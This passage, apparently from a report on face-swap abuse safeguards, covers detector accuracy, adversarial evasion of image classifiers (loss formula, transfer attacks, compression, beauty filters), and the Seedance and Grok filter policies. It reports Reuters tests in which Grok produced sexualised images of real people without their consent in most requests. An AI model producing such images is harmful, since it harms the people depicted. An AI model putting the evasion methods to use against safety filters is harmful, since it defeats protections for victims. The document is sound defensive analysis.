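Some pictures are both rendered and AI-generated. *GeRM* (2026) describes a generative model that starts from a physically based rendering and adds the irregular details of real photographs. The face would come from a 3D model and its fine texture from AI. The method is meant to remove the differences between renderings and photographs that a detector looks for. If animators adopt such tools, a filter trained on ordinary renderings will probably block more of their work.

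### Renderings of real people

Even a perfect detector would let through a rendering of a real person, because it checks whether a picture is a photograph or a rendering, not who it shows. In *I don't like my avatar*, Liu, Haque and Yumak (2025) made 3D doubles of 22 students and university staff. They filmed each participant from the front and side with a phone, turned the footage into a realistic head with Epic Games' MetaHuman software, then adjusted the skin and chose a matching hairstyle. Each head took about two hours to make, plus an hour to animate and render. They also made a cartoon version of each person with a simpler tool, which took about ten minutes.

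The participants came in pairs who knew each other. Each watched videos of their own doubles, their partner's and a stranger's, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I think that my avatar looks like me." The realistic doubles scored significantly higher than the cartoons for likeness in appearance, speech and facial expression.

Participants rated their own doubles as less realistic overall than their partner's or the stranger's. They also found the realistic versions eerier than the cartoons. The ratings for strangers are difficult to compare with the others because participants could not judge a likeness to someone they had never met, so the statements for those doubles referred to an "existing person" instead. Participants knew they were watching avatars, so the study does not show whether they would have mistaken one for a photograph.

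Building a double takes much more effort than uploading a photograph, so a filter that stops photographs would still deter many casual abusers. Liu and colleagues' method also needed the person's cooperation, including a recording of them showing their teeth, but other methods don't. Lin and colleagues built their likenesses from existing footage, including celebrity interviews. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which participants could match avatars made from ordinary photographs to pictures of the same people.

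The filter can also wrongly block images that show no real person. For example, a stop-motion animator may want to animate a photograph of a clay puppet. A detector would correctly identify the image as a photograph, so the tool would block it.

A likeness check against a list of protected people could catch some rendered doubles, but it would have the drawbacks of any such list. A face-recognition network trained on photographs might also miss a stylised double.

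## Deliberate evasion of face and image detectors

A filter that is accurate on ordinary uploads may miss far more when someone chooses and edits pictures to get past it. Most of the evidence concerns detectors of AI-generated or manipulated images, which a face-swap service hardly needs because all its output is fake. But these detectors work like most input and output filters, and researchers have measured their failures in detail.

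A detector can fail because an image is unlike its training data, because ordinary processing such as compression has changed the image, or because someone has computed a change that makes the detector misclassify it. These causes can't always be distinguished from a single upload. A messaging app may have blurred a picture, or someone may have blurred it to hide where it came from. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring note in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* that such alterations can be accidental or deliberate, and they test unfamiliar images separately from processed ones.

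### Images unlike the training data

According to surveys cited in *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (2026), detectors often learn cues that belong to one generator or one kind of processing. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences with AIGIBench, a benchmark of 25 test sets, each with equal numbers of real and fake images. The fakes in these sets come from newer text-to-image models, five face-swap methods and social networks, among other sources. The 11 detectors they tested had been retrained on 144,000 images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, with fakes from two older generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

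The table gives the percentage of fakes that three of the detectors recognised. SAFE and AIDE were the most accurate overall, and CLIPDetection recognised the most fakes on average.

| Source of the fakes | SAFE | AIDE | CLIPDetection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (used in training) | 99.9 | 95.3 | 98.9 |
| FLUX.1, text-to-image | 99.8 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| InstantID, new portraits of a given person | 99.9 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
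| DALL-E 3, text-to-image | 1.8 | 24.5 | 75.2 |
| SimSwap, face swap | 1.1 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| InSwap, face swap | 56.8 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Social networks | 16.4 | 18.4 | 55.5 |
| Average of all 25 sets | 63.0 | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| *Real images recognised, average* | *96.8* | *88.1* | *73.3* |

The 11 detectors performed worst on face swaps. On average, they detected about 6% of swaps across five face-swap methods, and three detected none. CLIPDetection did better than the others on social networks, but it also misclassified 47% of the real images in that test.

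The detectors were trained on images without faces, so this was a harsh test. That can't fully explain why they missed face swaps, though, because they recognised nearly all the InstantID portraits. A more likely reason is that InstantID generates the entire picture, while a face swap keeps much of a real photograph. Li and colleagues recommend adding face-swap images to the training data.

A later comparison confirms the pattern but also shows exceptions. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) tested 20 detectors on 1,000 authentic images and 1,000 from generators excluded from their training. Seven detectors classified almost every image as authentic. They correctly identified at least 96% of the authentic images but at most 5.5% of the generated ones, so their overall accuracy was about 50%. The best detector had an accuracy of 93.25%.

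Newer training data can fix much of this. Goria and Negri, in *The Generalization Gap in Synthetic Image Detection*, cite a test on social-media images in which a detector trained on a 2023 collection had an F1 score of 0.08, while one trained on a recent collection scored 0.86. F1 combines the share of fakes found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A developer who retrains regularly can therefore keep up with popular generators, but someone trying to evade the filter will look for whatever the latest training data left out.

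### Compression and beauty filters

AIGIBench also includes versions of the test images that were JPEG-compressed, given added noise, or shrunk and then enlarged. Compression impaired the detectors most. SAFE's detection rate for fakes fell from 63.0% to 0.0%, and AIDE's fell from 67.0% to 1.5%. Both recognised nearly all real images, but only because they classified nearly every image as real.

CLIPDetection still found 33.0% of the compressed fakes, down from 71.5%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images at any threshold, and guessing gives about 50% on a balanced test. Under compression, CLIPDetection's average precision fell only from 75.6% to 71.6%, so it kept most of its ability to rank fakes above real images, and a lower threshold could recover some of the missed fakes. SAFE's average precision fell from 82.6% to 48.7%, which is close to guessing,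 so changing its threshold would not solve the problem.

People can also weaken deepfake detectors without meaning to, by using beauty filters. *Face Authentication in the Deepfake Era*, Husseini's doctoral thesis at the French research institute EURECOM, tested three detectors on 232 real videos and 232 face swaps altered with popular social-media beauty filters. These filters smooth the skin, add make-up and reshape features such as the nose. The thesis measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real video. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The filters lowered the detectors' AUCs from 0.91 to 0.76, from 0.81 to 0.66 and from 0.80 to 0.64.

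The beauty filter affected the detectors differently. Two gave beautified videos higher scores, as if the filter were another manipulation, so they caught more fakes but raised more false alarms. The third gave them slightly lower scores and missed more fakes. Husseini suggests this happened because part of the third detector was trained to reconstruct faces from genuine footage alone, without examples of manipulation, and the filter may have hidden some of the traces left by the swap.

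Human viewers behaved like the first two detectors. In a test with 21 participants, they recognised 70% of the plain fakes and 76% of the beautified ones, but their overall accuracy fell from 69% to 66%. Half of the videos were real, so the participants must have mistaken about 44% of the beautified real videos for fakes, compared with 32% of the plain ones.

### Changes computed to fool a classifier

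An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, in a way calculated to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, define the attack as a search for the change *δ* that solves

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*, *θ*), subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* is the original image as a list of pixel values, and *δ* is a list of the amounts added to each value. The correct label *y* is 1 for an AI-generated image and 0 for a real one, and *θ* is the detector's weights. The loss *L* measures how wrong the detector is. It is usually −ln of the probability the detector gives the correct label, which is about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. ‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and *ε* is the limit on it. If *ε* is one brightness level, a value of 120 can change only to 119 or 121.

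The attack works because an image has many pixels. Each one changes very little, but the changes all push the detector's score in the same direction, whereas random noise pushes it both ways and mostly cancels out. Eddoubi and colleagues found that their computed changes lowered the AUC of seven detectors by 65% to 87% on average, depending on the size limit. Random noise within the same limits lowered it by only 10% to 16%.

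The weakness has been known since at least 2020, when Carlini and Farid reduced a leading detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with full access to it, and to 0.22 with no access (*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*). An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because the detector tends to rank real images as more suspicious than fakes. Detectors have improved a good deal since then, but not at resisting such attacks. With full access, Eddoubi and colleagues lowered the AUC of all seven detectors to 0.05 or less. They do not claim that their changes are always invisible, and the larger ones measurably distort the picture.

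### What an attacker can learn about the filter

If the filter runs on the attacker's device, the attacker has its weights. They can calculate which changes raise the loss and test as many versions as they like without anyone seeing the failures. Someone with that much control could usually just delete the filter, so the greater danger is when a company uses the same model in its app and on its server, because attackers can practise on the app's copy to get past the server's.

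A server that answers only yes or no reveals much less than one that returns a numerical score. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and two refusals in a row don't tell the attacker whether the second picture came closer to passing than the first, as scores would. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas point out in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) that attacks based on a detector's answers, with or without scores, are often impractical because they need so many queries.

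But an attacker may not need the detector's answers, because a change computed against one detector often works on another. The attacker can prepare a picture on their own machine with publicly available models and submit it once. Serrano and colleagues tested this on five detectors of face swaps and face reenactment. Their strongest attack succeeded on 99.6% of images when computed against an exact copy of the target detector, and on 89.8% when computed against a different detector trained on the same data.

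When the images also came from a second collection that the detectors had not seen in training, the figure was 66.7%. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts every altered image that the detector misclassified, apparently including those it would have misclassified without the alteration, and the detectors were already much weaker on the second collection.

How well an attack carries over depends on how similar the detectors are. In the *RAID* experiments, changes computed against a detector based on CLIP, the image-and-text model behind Stable Diffusion's safety filter, also defeated the other CLIP-based detectors, whose AUC fell to 0.20 or less. Two detectors based on convolutional networks, an older design, kept an AUC of at least 0.93 against the same changes. Keeping a filter's design secret therefore gives some protection, but it is limited because an attacker can compute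 one change against several types of detector at once. When Eddoubi and colleagues did this, the AUC of the two convolutional detectors fell from 0.99 to 0.13 and 0.26, although neither detector had been used to compute this change.

Researchers also tested 50 altered fakes on two commercial services whose models they could not see. One service recognised 66% of the originals but none of the altered versions. The other's recognition rate fell from 60% to 44%. The sample is small, but it shows that an attacker can considerably reduce recognition without sending the service any practice queries.

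### Which direction the errors take

In most of these studies, the dangerous error is mistaking a fake for a real image. A filter that accepts only renderings fails in the opposite way, by mistaking a photograph for a rendering, so the results don't apply to it directly.

Compression may be harmless for safety. If a rendering filter reacted to it as SAFE did, by classifying everything as a camera image, it would block animators' characters but still block photographs. It might not react this way, though. The rendering detectors that Xu and Nguyen and their colleagues built also lost accuracy on compressed or shrunken images, but overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of image they got wrong.

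Beauty filters are more worrying here. They moved two of the three detectors in the EURECOM experiment towards "fake", and smooth skin can also make a face look rendered. A beautified selfie might therefore get past a rendering-only filter by accident. This is a guess, since Husseini tested deepfake detectors rather than rendering-only filters.

Carlini and Farid tested whether computed changes could make fake images pass as real and real images pass as fake. To make the detector misclassify half of the fake images, they had to change about 1% of the pixels by the smallest possible amount. They were surprised that real images required more changes, to just under 7% of the pixels, but this is still a tiny alteration. *RAID* contains both altered photographs and altered fakes, and its very low AUCs suggest that both directions work, although the measure combines them. Xu and colleagues also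 cite a 2022 method for converting faces from natural to computer-generated and back to defeat forensic tests, so researchers have at least worked on the attack that matters for an animation tool.

Rendering filters, nudity classifiers and likeness checks probably share the general weakness, because they are neural networks of the same broad kind. The percentages will differ, and a developer would have to measure them for each filter.

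An output filter on a server should be harder to fool with computed changes than an input filter. The attacker can set every pixel of an upload, but the generator redraws the face before the output filter checks it, so any change would have to survive the generator and still fool the filter. A face swap alters the rest of the target image much less, so this advantage is probably smaller for a nudity classifier than for a likeness check.

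### Repeated attempts

A filter with a low miss rate can still fail against someone who is patient. If each attempt has a probability *p* of passing and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.05, 14 attempts give a better than even chance, and 20 give a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Most filters give the same answer each time they receive the same file, so sending it again doesn't help. Twenty photographs from one holiday have similar lighting and come from the same camera, so if the filter recognises one, it will probably recognise the others, and 64% is too high. The figure is too low for an attacker who learns from each refusal or has prepared the pictures against a similar model. It best fits someone, such as a former partner or a classmate, who has varied photographs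 of one person and no technical skill.

A developer who reports that a filter stops 95% of forbidden uploads has measured the chance of stopping a single picture, but the person pictured needs the filter to stop every forbidden upload that shows them.

### Defences and what they gain

The standard defence against computed changes is adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Serrano and colleagues tried many versions of it. The table shows the average success rate (%) of three attacks on the original detectors and on detectors retrained with images from all three attacks.

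| How the attacker prepared the images | Original | Retrained on attacks against its own design | Retrained on attacks against several designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector design, familiar images | 85.7 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Different design, familiar images | 68.7 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Same design, unfamiliar images | 53.0 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| Different design, unfamiliar images | 55.8 | 60.8 | 57.0 |

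Retraining helps greatly on familiar images and barely reduces ordinary accuracy. On images from another collection it brings no gain, and the retrained detectors did slightly worse than the originals. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had adapted too closely to the alterations in the training set. The defence also depends on including the right attack in training. When the researchers left one of the three attacks out of the training data and then tested it, it succeeded 30% to 36% of the time, even with familiar images and the same design.

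The 1.1% figure comes from test images that the researchers altered to fool the original detectors, not the retrained ones. Someone with a copy of the retrained detector could compute new changes against it, and would probably succeed more often.

Another option is to process each upload before the filter examines it, to try to destroy the computed change. In the *RAID* tests, shrinking the images reduced the attack's effect on one detector's AUC from a 98% loss to a 4% loss, but only from 87% to 61% on another. Eddoubi and colleagues had not designed their changes to survive processing and say that an attacker could do so. Compression helped less. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that light compression helps slightly, but stronger compression cancels the benefit because it also removes the traces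 that the detector needs. SAFE could not recognise any compressed fakes, so compressing uploads would harm a detector like it more than the attack would.

A developer can also look for the alteration itself. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) smooths an image and measures how much the detector's score changes, since smoothing should disrupt a computed change more than a genuine feature. The strength of this signal varied among six detectors built on the same underlying model, depending on how their developers fine-tuned them.

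Several detectors are harder to fool than one if they work differently. A second CLIP-based filter would add little to the first, but a convolutional one would at least force the attacker to prepare for both types. *Déjà VAE* (2026) likewise suggests pairing detectors that are sensitive to processing with ones that are not. Combining filters produces more false positives if any one of them can block an upload. For example, if three filters each block 5% of legitimate uploads and their errors are independent, the service blocks about 14% of legitimate uploads.

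Rate limits and account bans restrict repeated attempts, whatever their cause, but a ban does not stop a picture that passes on the first try. Neither Serrano nor Eddoubi and their colleagues tested these measures, so their benefit has to be calculated. Suppose a service bans an account after three blocked uploads. At a miss rate of 5%, an attacker with 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting a picture through, and the ban reduces this to about 14%. With five accounts, the attacker has 15 attempts and a 54% chance, so the ban's effect depends on how well the service stops people from opening new accounts.

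A ban after three blocks would also affect many honest customers. If the filter wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate uploads, someone who uploads 100 pictures has an 88% chance of at least three blocks. A developer would do better to count blocks within a short period, or to have a person review the account before closing it. A change of a few brightness levels that switches a classifier's label from "nude" to "not nude" makes no difference to a human reviewer.

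Husseini doubts that retraining is enough to handle beauty filters and compression, because new filters appear every day. He recommends a separate detector for the filters and proposes checking the raw data from the camera's sensor, before any software has improved the picture. Checking raw data suits a bank that asks customers to film themselves in its own app, but it would not help a face-swap service that accepts old photographs, because the raw data for those no longer exists.

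## Seedance 2.0 and Grok: hosted services that block real people

Users of a hosted service cannot delete its filter or retrain its model, so the safeguard depends on what the provider decides to check and where. Two large services, Seedance 2.0 and Grok, had problems with both decisions in 2026. Seedance 2.0 is a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that can also make and edit pictures.

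Seedance 2.0 and Grok are general-purpose generators, not dedicated face-swap tools, but both can turn a photograph of a person into new images of that person, which is what an abuser wants from a face swap. According to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), users can combine up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips with written instructions, and can edit chosen characters in existing footage. Using a portrait and a video as references comes close to a face swap or face reenactment. Grok needs only a photograph of a clothed person and a one-sentence prompt to generate new images of them.

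### Seedance from February to April

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 for testing on February 7 in Jimeng, its Chinese app for AI images and video. Two days later Pan Tianhong, a popular video maker, demonstrated the model with a single photograph of himself. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reported that the model recreated his voice and office and showed him from behind. Pan told CGTN (2026) that he had supplied no recording or text. The model had presumably learned his voice from his published videos.

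Jimeng responded the same day. Its operators said they would no longer allow "real-human-like photos or videos" as references, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. Jimeng and ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao also added a live check, in which people record their own face and voice before the app makes a digital avatar of them. By the official launch on February 12, ByteDance required identity verification or prior legal authorisation to use a real person's portrait as a reference.

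Sixth Tone describes the upload block as a block on celebrity faces, but Jimeng's own wording also covers private people, who are the usual victims of image abuse. Blocking the photograph also stopped the voice copying, so ByteDance did not have to build a detector for cloned voices first.

A second dispute followed when a Seedance video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt went viral. Six Hollywood studios sent cease-and-desist letters, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026). In late March, ByteDance nevertheless began releasing the model abroad through its video editor CapCut, starting with paying users in seven countries in Asia and Latin America.

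*Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) states that CapCut restricted videos made from pictures or footage with real faces "in this initial rollout". It mentions no exception for people who verify their identity, so CapCut's rule seems to have been stricter than the one from February. CapCut also blocks prompts and uploads that break its policies, checks the generated video before showing it to the user, and adds an invisible watermark meant to identify the video even after someone has altered it or shared it elsewhere.

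On April 14, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, opened Seedance 2.0 to outside developers through an API. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) reports that users could authorise a face through the service's console or choose from more than 10,000 ready-made virtual avatars. About two months after suspending the use of real faces, ByteDance was allowing them under conditions, at least for some customers.

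A block on uploaded faces doesn't apply to faces that users describe in words. Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026) tells users of its Firefly service that they can still generate human faces by describing them in a prompt. This is harmless for an invented character, but users can also describe a celebrity the model can already depict. The Next Web mentions tests in which prompts still produced characters that evoked a real person without quite reproducing them. Only a check on the prompt or the output can catch this. YingTu's vendor guide *Seedance 2.0 Human Face* (2026) states that BytePlus, ByteDance's overseas cloud business, documents a filter against outputs that resemble public figures but does not present it as complete.

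### Cartoon, invented and verified people

Developers who use Seedance 2.0 through the cloud service have three routes, one each for stylised characters, realistic but fictional people, and real people. ByteDance's launch announcement states only the condition for real people, so the details come mostly from companies that give their own customers access to the model. Two useful accounts are *Seedance 2.0 Asset Library (Character-Consistent Video)* by APIYI, a reseller, and *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, from the documentation for ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows.

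Users can generally submit a cartoon or anime character directly. To use a realistic face that belongs to no real person, they first have to register it by uploading it to an asset library. After about 13 seconds they receive an ID, which they use in place of the picture in requests to the generator.

Real people have to verify themselves by opening a link on their phone, logging in to their own Volcano Engine account and completing a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a living person, not a photograph or recording, is in front of the camera. ComfyUI says this takes less than a minute. ByteDance then issues a group ID for that person. When the customer later uploads another picture under that ID, the system accepts it if it matches the verified face.

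Secure Swap and similar methods protect only the people on a list. Under ByteDance's rule, no one's face can be used until that person has verified it, so ByteDance needs verification data only from people who want to appear.

The matching is also easier, because the system compares an upload with one face instead of a long list. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, a stranger's picture would pass once in 100,000 attempts, however many other people have verified. But a false match is more serious here than on a protected list, because it lets a picture through instead of blocking one.

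Strict matching inconveniences honest customers. According to APIYI, the system checks one frame from every second of a video, and every frame has to pass. Profile views and blur can make a frame fail. If the system recognised the right person in 98% of frames and its errors were independent, it would still reject about 26% of legitimate 15-second clips.

A liveness check shows that the person was present and cooperated once, but not that they approve of a particular video. YingTu describes a fuller procedure at BytePlus, in which an actor receives an invitation and confirms the authorisation before the check. The customer can still reuse the ID afterwards without asking the actor again. An actor who agreed to a shoe advertisement would have to rely on the contract and ByteDance's other filters to prevent more harmful uses. A controlling partner might also pressure someone into completing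 the check, which takes a minute. Freed and colleagues found that abusers often had the victim's phone or account, and a check that requires a login and a face offers little protection when the victim is in the same room and afraid.

APIYI's customers all share one Volcano Engine account, and Volcano Engine does not check which customer an ID belongs to. The person gives consent to one customer, but any customer who has the ID can use it, so APIYI warns customers to keep their IDs secret. ByteDance could limit this access by tying each ID to a named customer and purpose, and by letting the verified person see and revoke its uses.

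### Invented faces that the filter takes for real ones

Registration of virtual people exists largely because of false positives. *Why Does Seedance 2.0 Block Face Assets?*, by the reseller APIYI, explains that ByteDance's safety system checks the image itself and does not rely on a customer's statement that it came from an AI model. The system may therefore classify a highly realistic invented face as "possibly containing a real person" and refuse it.

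APIYI gives no error rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. Some errors are unavoidable, since a good synthetic portrait is made to resemble a photograph. Ignoring the customer's statement also makes sense, because an abuser would say the same thing.

Registration limits the damage from such errors. Once the library has accepted a character, the customer can use its ID in any number of videos without the face filter repeating the same uncertain check.

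The difficulty is deciding which portraits to register. APIYI describes the process for virtual people as fully automatic and without review, but also states in its documentation that the virtual route rejects photographs of real people. It does not explain how the system distinguishes the two. If registration used the same classifier as the upload filter, it would reject the same invented faces, so it presumably uses other evidence or accepts a higher risk of admitting real people. It might compare the portrait with pictures of known people. That would work better for film stars than for private people, and so would partly weaken a rule that protects everyone by default.

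Records of where an image came from would be better evidence than its appearance. ByteDance could use watermarks or logs to recognise a face that its own model generated. APIYI's documentation is inconsistent about whether the filter accepts such faces. One page says that customers can reuse Seedance output from the past 30 days as a reference, while another says that a face is not automatically exempt from the filter because Seedance generated it.

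False positives can also cost money. According to APIYI, customers without a framework agreement pay Volcano Engine a six-figure sum in yuan (at least about $14,700) a year for a private asset library. APIYI includes the library in its own prices and has an interest in making the official route look expensive. If the figure is right, a small studio with a realistic heroine has a strong reason to use a reseller, which puts one more company between ByteDance and the person making the video.

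### Different rules for the same model

According to the newsletter article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, customers can use Seedance 2.0 through CapCut, ByteDance's website Dreamina, its two cloud businesses and third-party services. The rule for real faces varied among them.

In July 2026, Adobe still refused any reference picture or video in which Firefly detected a real human face, and suggested that users choose a different model. Luma AI's *Seedance 2.0 Basics* (2026) warns that the model may block clearly identifiable realistic faces and recommends stylised characters. invideo, a video-making service, suggests illustrated or 3D-rendered characters. On these services, Seedance had nearly the filter that Girbig and colleagues wanted for their animation tool, one that accepts renderings and refuses photographs.

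ComfyUI's customers could use real people after the liveness check. HeyGen, which makes digital doubles of its customers, says that Seedance bars human faces from its public API but that verified customers can appear through HeyGen because it runs its own consent and identity checks. It also claims that no other platform can offer this, which is inconsistent with ComfyUI's documentation. At least one other reseller asks only for a declaration that the person in the picture has agreed, although it still refuses recognisable public figures and sexual content involving minors.

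The default block on real people seems to come from ByteDance, since Luma AI and APIYI both attribute it to the platform behind them, but the exceptions differ between services. An actor who had agreed to appear in a video could be turned away by Adobe but accepted by ComfyUI after a minute on camera, or elsewhere after someone ticked a few boxes. For someone who fears abuse, the weakest exception matters most, because an abuser can avoid Adobe's strict rule by using another service.

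A declaration is the weakest of these checks. It reminds honest users of the rule and may help hold dishonest ones responsible later, but anyone prepared to make a sexual video of a colleague would presumably lie about having permission. Unless ByteDance runs a further check, it is leaving the decision to the user it should be checking.

ByteDance has since replaced the model with Seedance 2.5, which accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references, according to its July 31 announcement, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). A filter now has up to 40 images and video clips to check per request, instead of 12. In August, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, said that ByteDance had adopted its feedback and added safeguards, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). The studios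 care mainly about their characters and actors, so their approval is weak evidence that the safeguards protect anyone else. None of these accounts measures how many photographs of real people get past the filters.

### Grok's restriction and the Reuters tests

Some measurements exist for Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that governments around the world criticised xAI in early January 2026, after users made a surge of sexualised images of women and children with the chatbot. Many of the requests were public, as people on Musk's social network X replied to a photograph and asked the Grok account to undress the person in it.

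On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop its Grok account from producing edited pictures of real people in bikinis or other revealing clothes. The restriction applied to all X users, including paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also promised further limits in places where such content is illegal, but did not specify which places.

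This rule is harder to apply than ByteDance's. Seedance's filter can block a realistic face whatever the user wants to do with it. Grok still edits photographs of people, so it has to recognise when an edit would break the rule by showing a real person in certain kinds of clothing. A nudity filter would not be enough, because bikinis are not nudity. xAI also can't simply ban revealing pictures, since Musk has said that Grok may allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film (InternetUA, *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI*, 2026). CapCut prohibits nudity altogether.

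Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by nine of the agency's reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told the chatbot invented stories in which the people pictured were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

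In the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In the second round, on January 27 and 28, it fulfilled 29 of 43 requests, or 67%. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which both carried the Reuters text, give the same counts.

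Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. Chance is a plausible explanation, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if nothing had changed and the requests were independent. The first round began on the day of the announcement, so xAI may not have finished introducing the measures. That explanation does not apply to the second round, which came two weeks later.

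The test was an easy one for the filter because the reporters used ordinary language, did not disguise their aim and volunteered that the subject had not agreed. A user who didn't mention consent would have given Grok less reason to refuse. But the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the figures don't show how Grok would have handled the worst requests. The nine reporters, who wrote their own prompts, were also not a random sample of users.

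Across both rounds, Grok failed to fulfil 24 requests, but it replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases. In the other 17, it sent a generic error message, did not respond, or drew somebody else, apparently an invented person. Each of these outcomes may have been a deliberate safeguard or a malfunction, and an outside tester cannot easily tell which, so a refusal rate can overstate how much a filter recognises.

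Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. Hosted services could evidently refuse such requests in January 2026, at least when users stated the problem so openly.

Meta told Reuters that its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate imagery, and OpenAI said it had safeguards and monitored use of its products. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies," and neither X nor xAI answered detailed questions about the images or said what they had changed between the two rounds.

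### X, the chatbot and the website

The January announcement named the Grok account, which answers people in public posts on X. Reuters found that this account had stopped producing sexualised images in large numbers, but the Grok chatbot still made them on request. By then, Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks on Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had called the announcement a welcome development.

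Public posts were the most visible part of the problem and arguably the most harmful, because the victim's acquaintances could see the result under the original photograph. Restricting them was worthwhile, but users could still get a picture from the chatbot privately and post it anywhere. Reuters does not separate results from the phone app and the website, so readers cannot tell from its figures whether the two differed.

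In June, a WIRED investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some were stylised and others looked photorealistic. After WIRED asked about them, some of the material became unavailable, and X removed some posts for breaking its rules.

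Some of the images found on the website in June might have been made before the restriction. Their presence still shows that xAI was not reliably checking what it hosted, although it could have run its filters over stored pictures at any time. Clubic adds that people were openly sharing advice on evading the limits. Canada's privacy commissioner had so far seen no evidence that the new measures worked, according to InternetUA's summary of the commissioner's preliminary findings.

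In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). A lawsuit may deter others, but it comes after the images have been made.

*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon have filed lawsuits accusing SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of misleading consumers about its safeguards against non-consensual sexual imagery. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Virginia filed its case on November 23, and both cases were still undecided in early December.

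### Whether a face looks real and whether the person agreed

ByteDance's upload filter checks whether a face looks real, while the liveness route checks whether a particular person has taken part. The two checks give different results for many ordinary pictures.

| Picture that a user uploads | Filter for realistic faces | Check for the person's consent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own photograph | Blocks it | Allows it after verification |
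| A classmate's photograph | Blocks it | Blocks it unless the classmate verifies |
| A realistic face that belongs to nobody | Often blocks it | Cannot apply, because there is nobody to ask |
| A cartoon of a real person | Allows it | Would block it, if the system recognised the person |

The filter for realistic faces costs little to run, needs no personal data beyond the upload and protects people who have never heard of the service, but it also blocks many harmless uses. The consent check allows the most obvious of these, though it requires collecting face data and takes somebody a minute to complete.

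Seedance runs its consent check only if its filter flags a face as possibly real. If the filter misses 5% of photographs, the people in those photographs get no consent check, however reliable the liveness test is. A service could avoid this by requiring an ID for every human face, including cartoons, but it would then have to register many harmless characters.

Grok had no comparable consent check. When reporters told it that the subject objected, it still produced the image most of the time. A verification step would suit this problem fairly well, because people may reasonably want to see themselves in a swimsuit, but the same edit of a stranger is abuse. xAI would have to require the step in the chatbot, the app and the website as well as on X, or users would switch to a version without it.

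A dedicated face-swap service could use a liveness check for the source face. Customers who want to put themselves into a film scene would verify once, and each friend who wants to join in would need a minute to verify by phone. The service would also need a rule for the person in the target image, because the swap uses that person's body and a check on the source face does not protect them. Political satire would suffer most, because few politicians would complete a liveness check to approve a joke about themselves.

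## An audit of 155 face-swap apps, and the rules that require filters

Journalists soon noticed when safeguards failed on the well-known models run by ByteDance and xAI. The hundreds of small face-swap apps in Apple's App Store and on Google Play get much less scrutiny. In May 2026, Daffalla and colleagues published a systematic test of 155 of these apps to find out whether someone with two pictures and no technical skill could put a clothed person's face on a nude body. In 109 of the apps, every attempt worked.

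### Choosing and testing the apps

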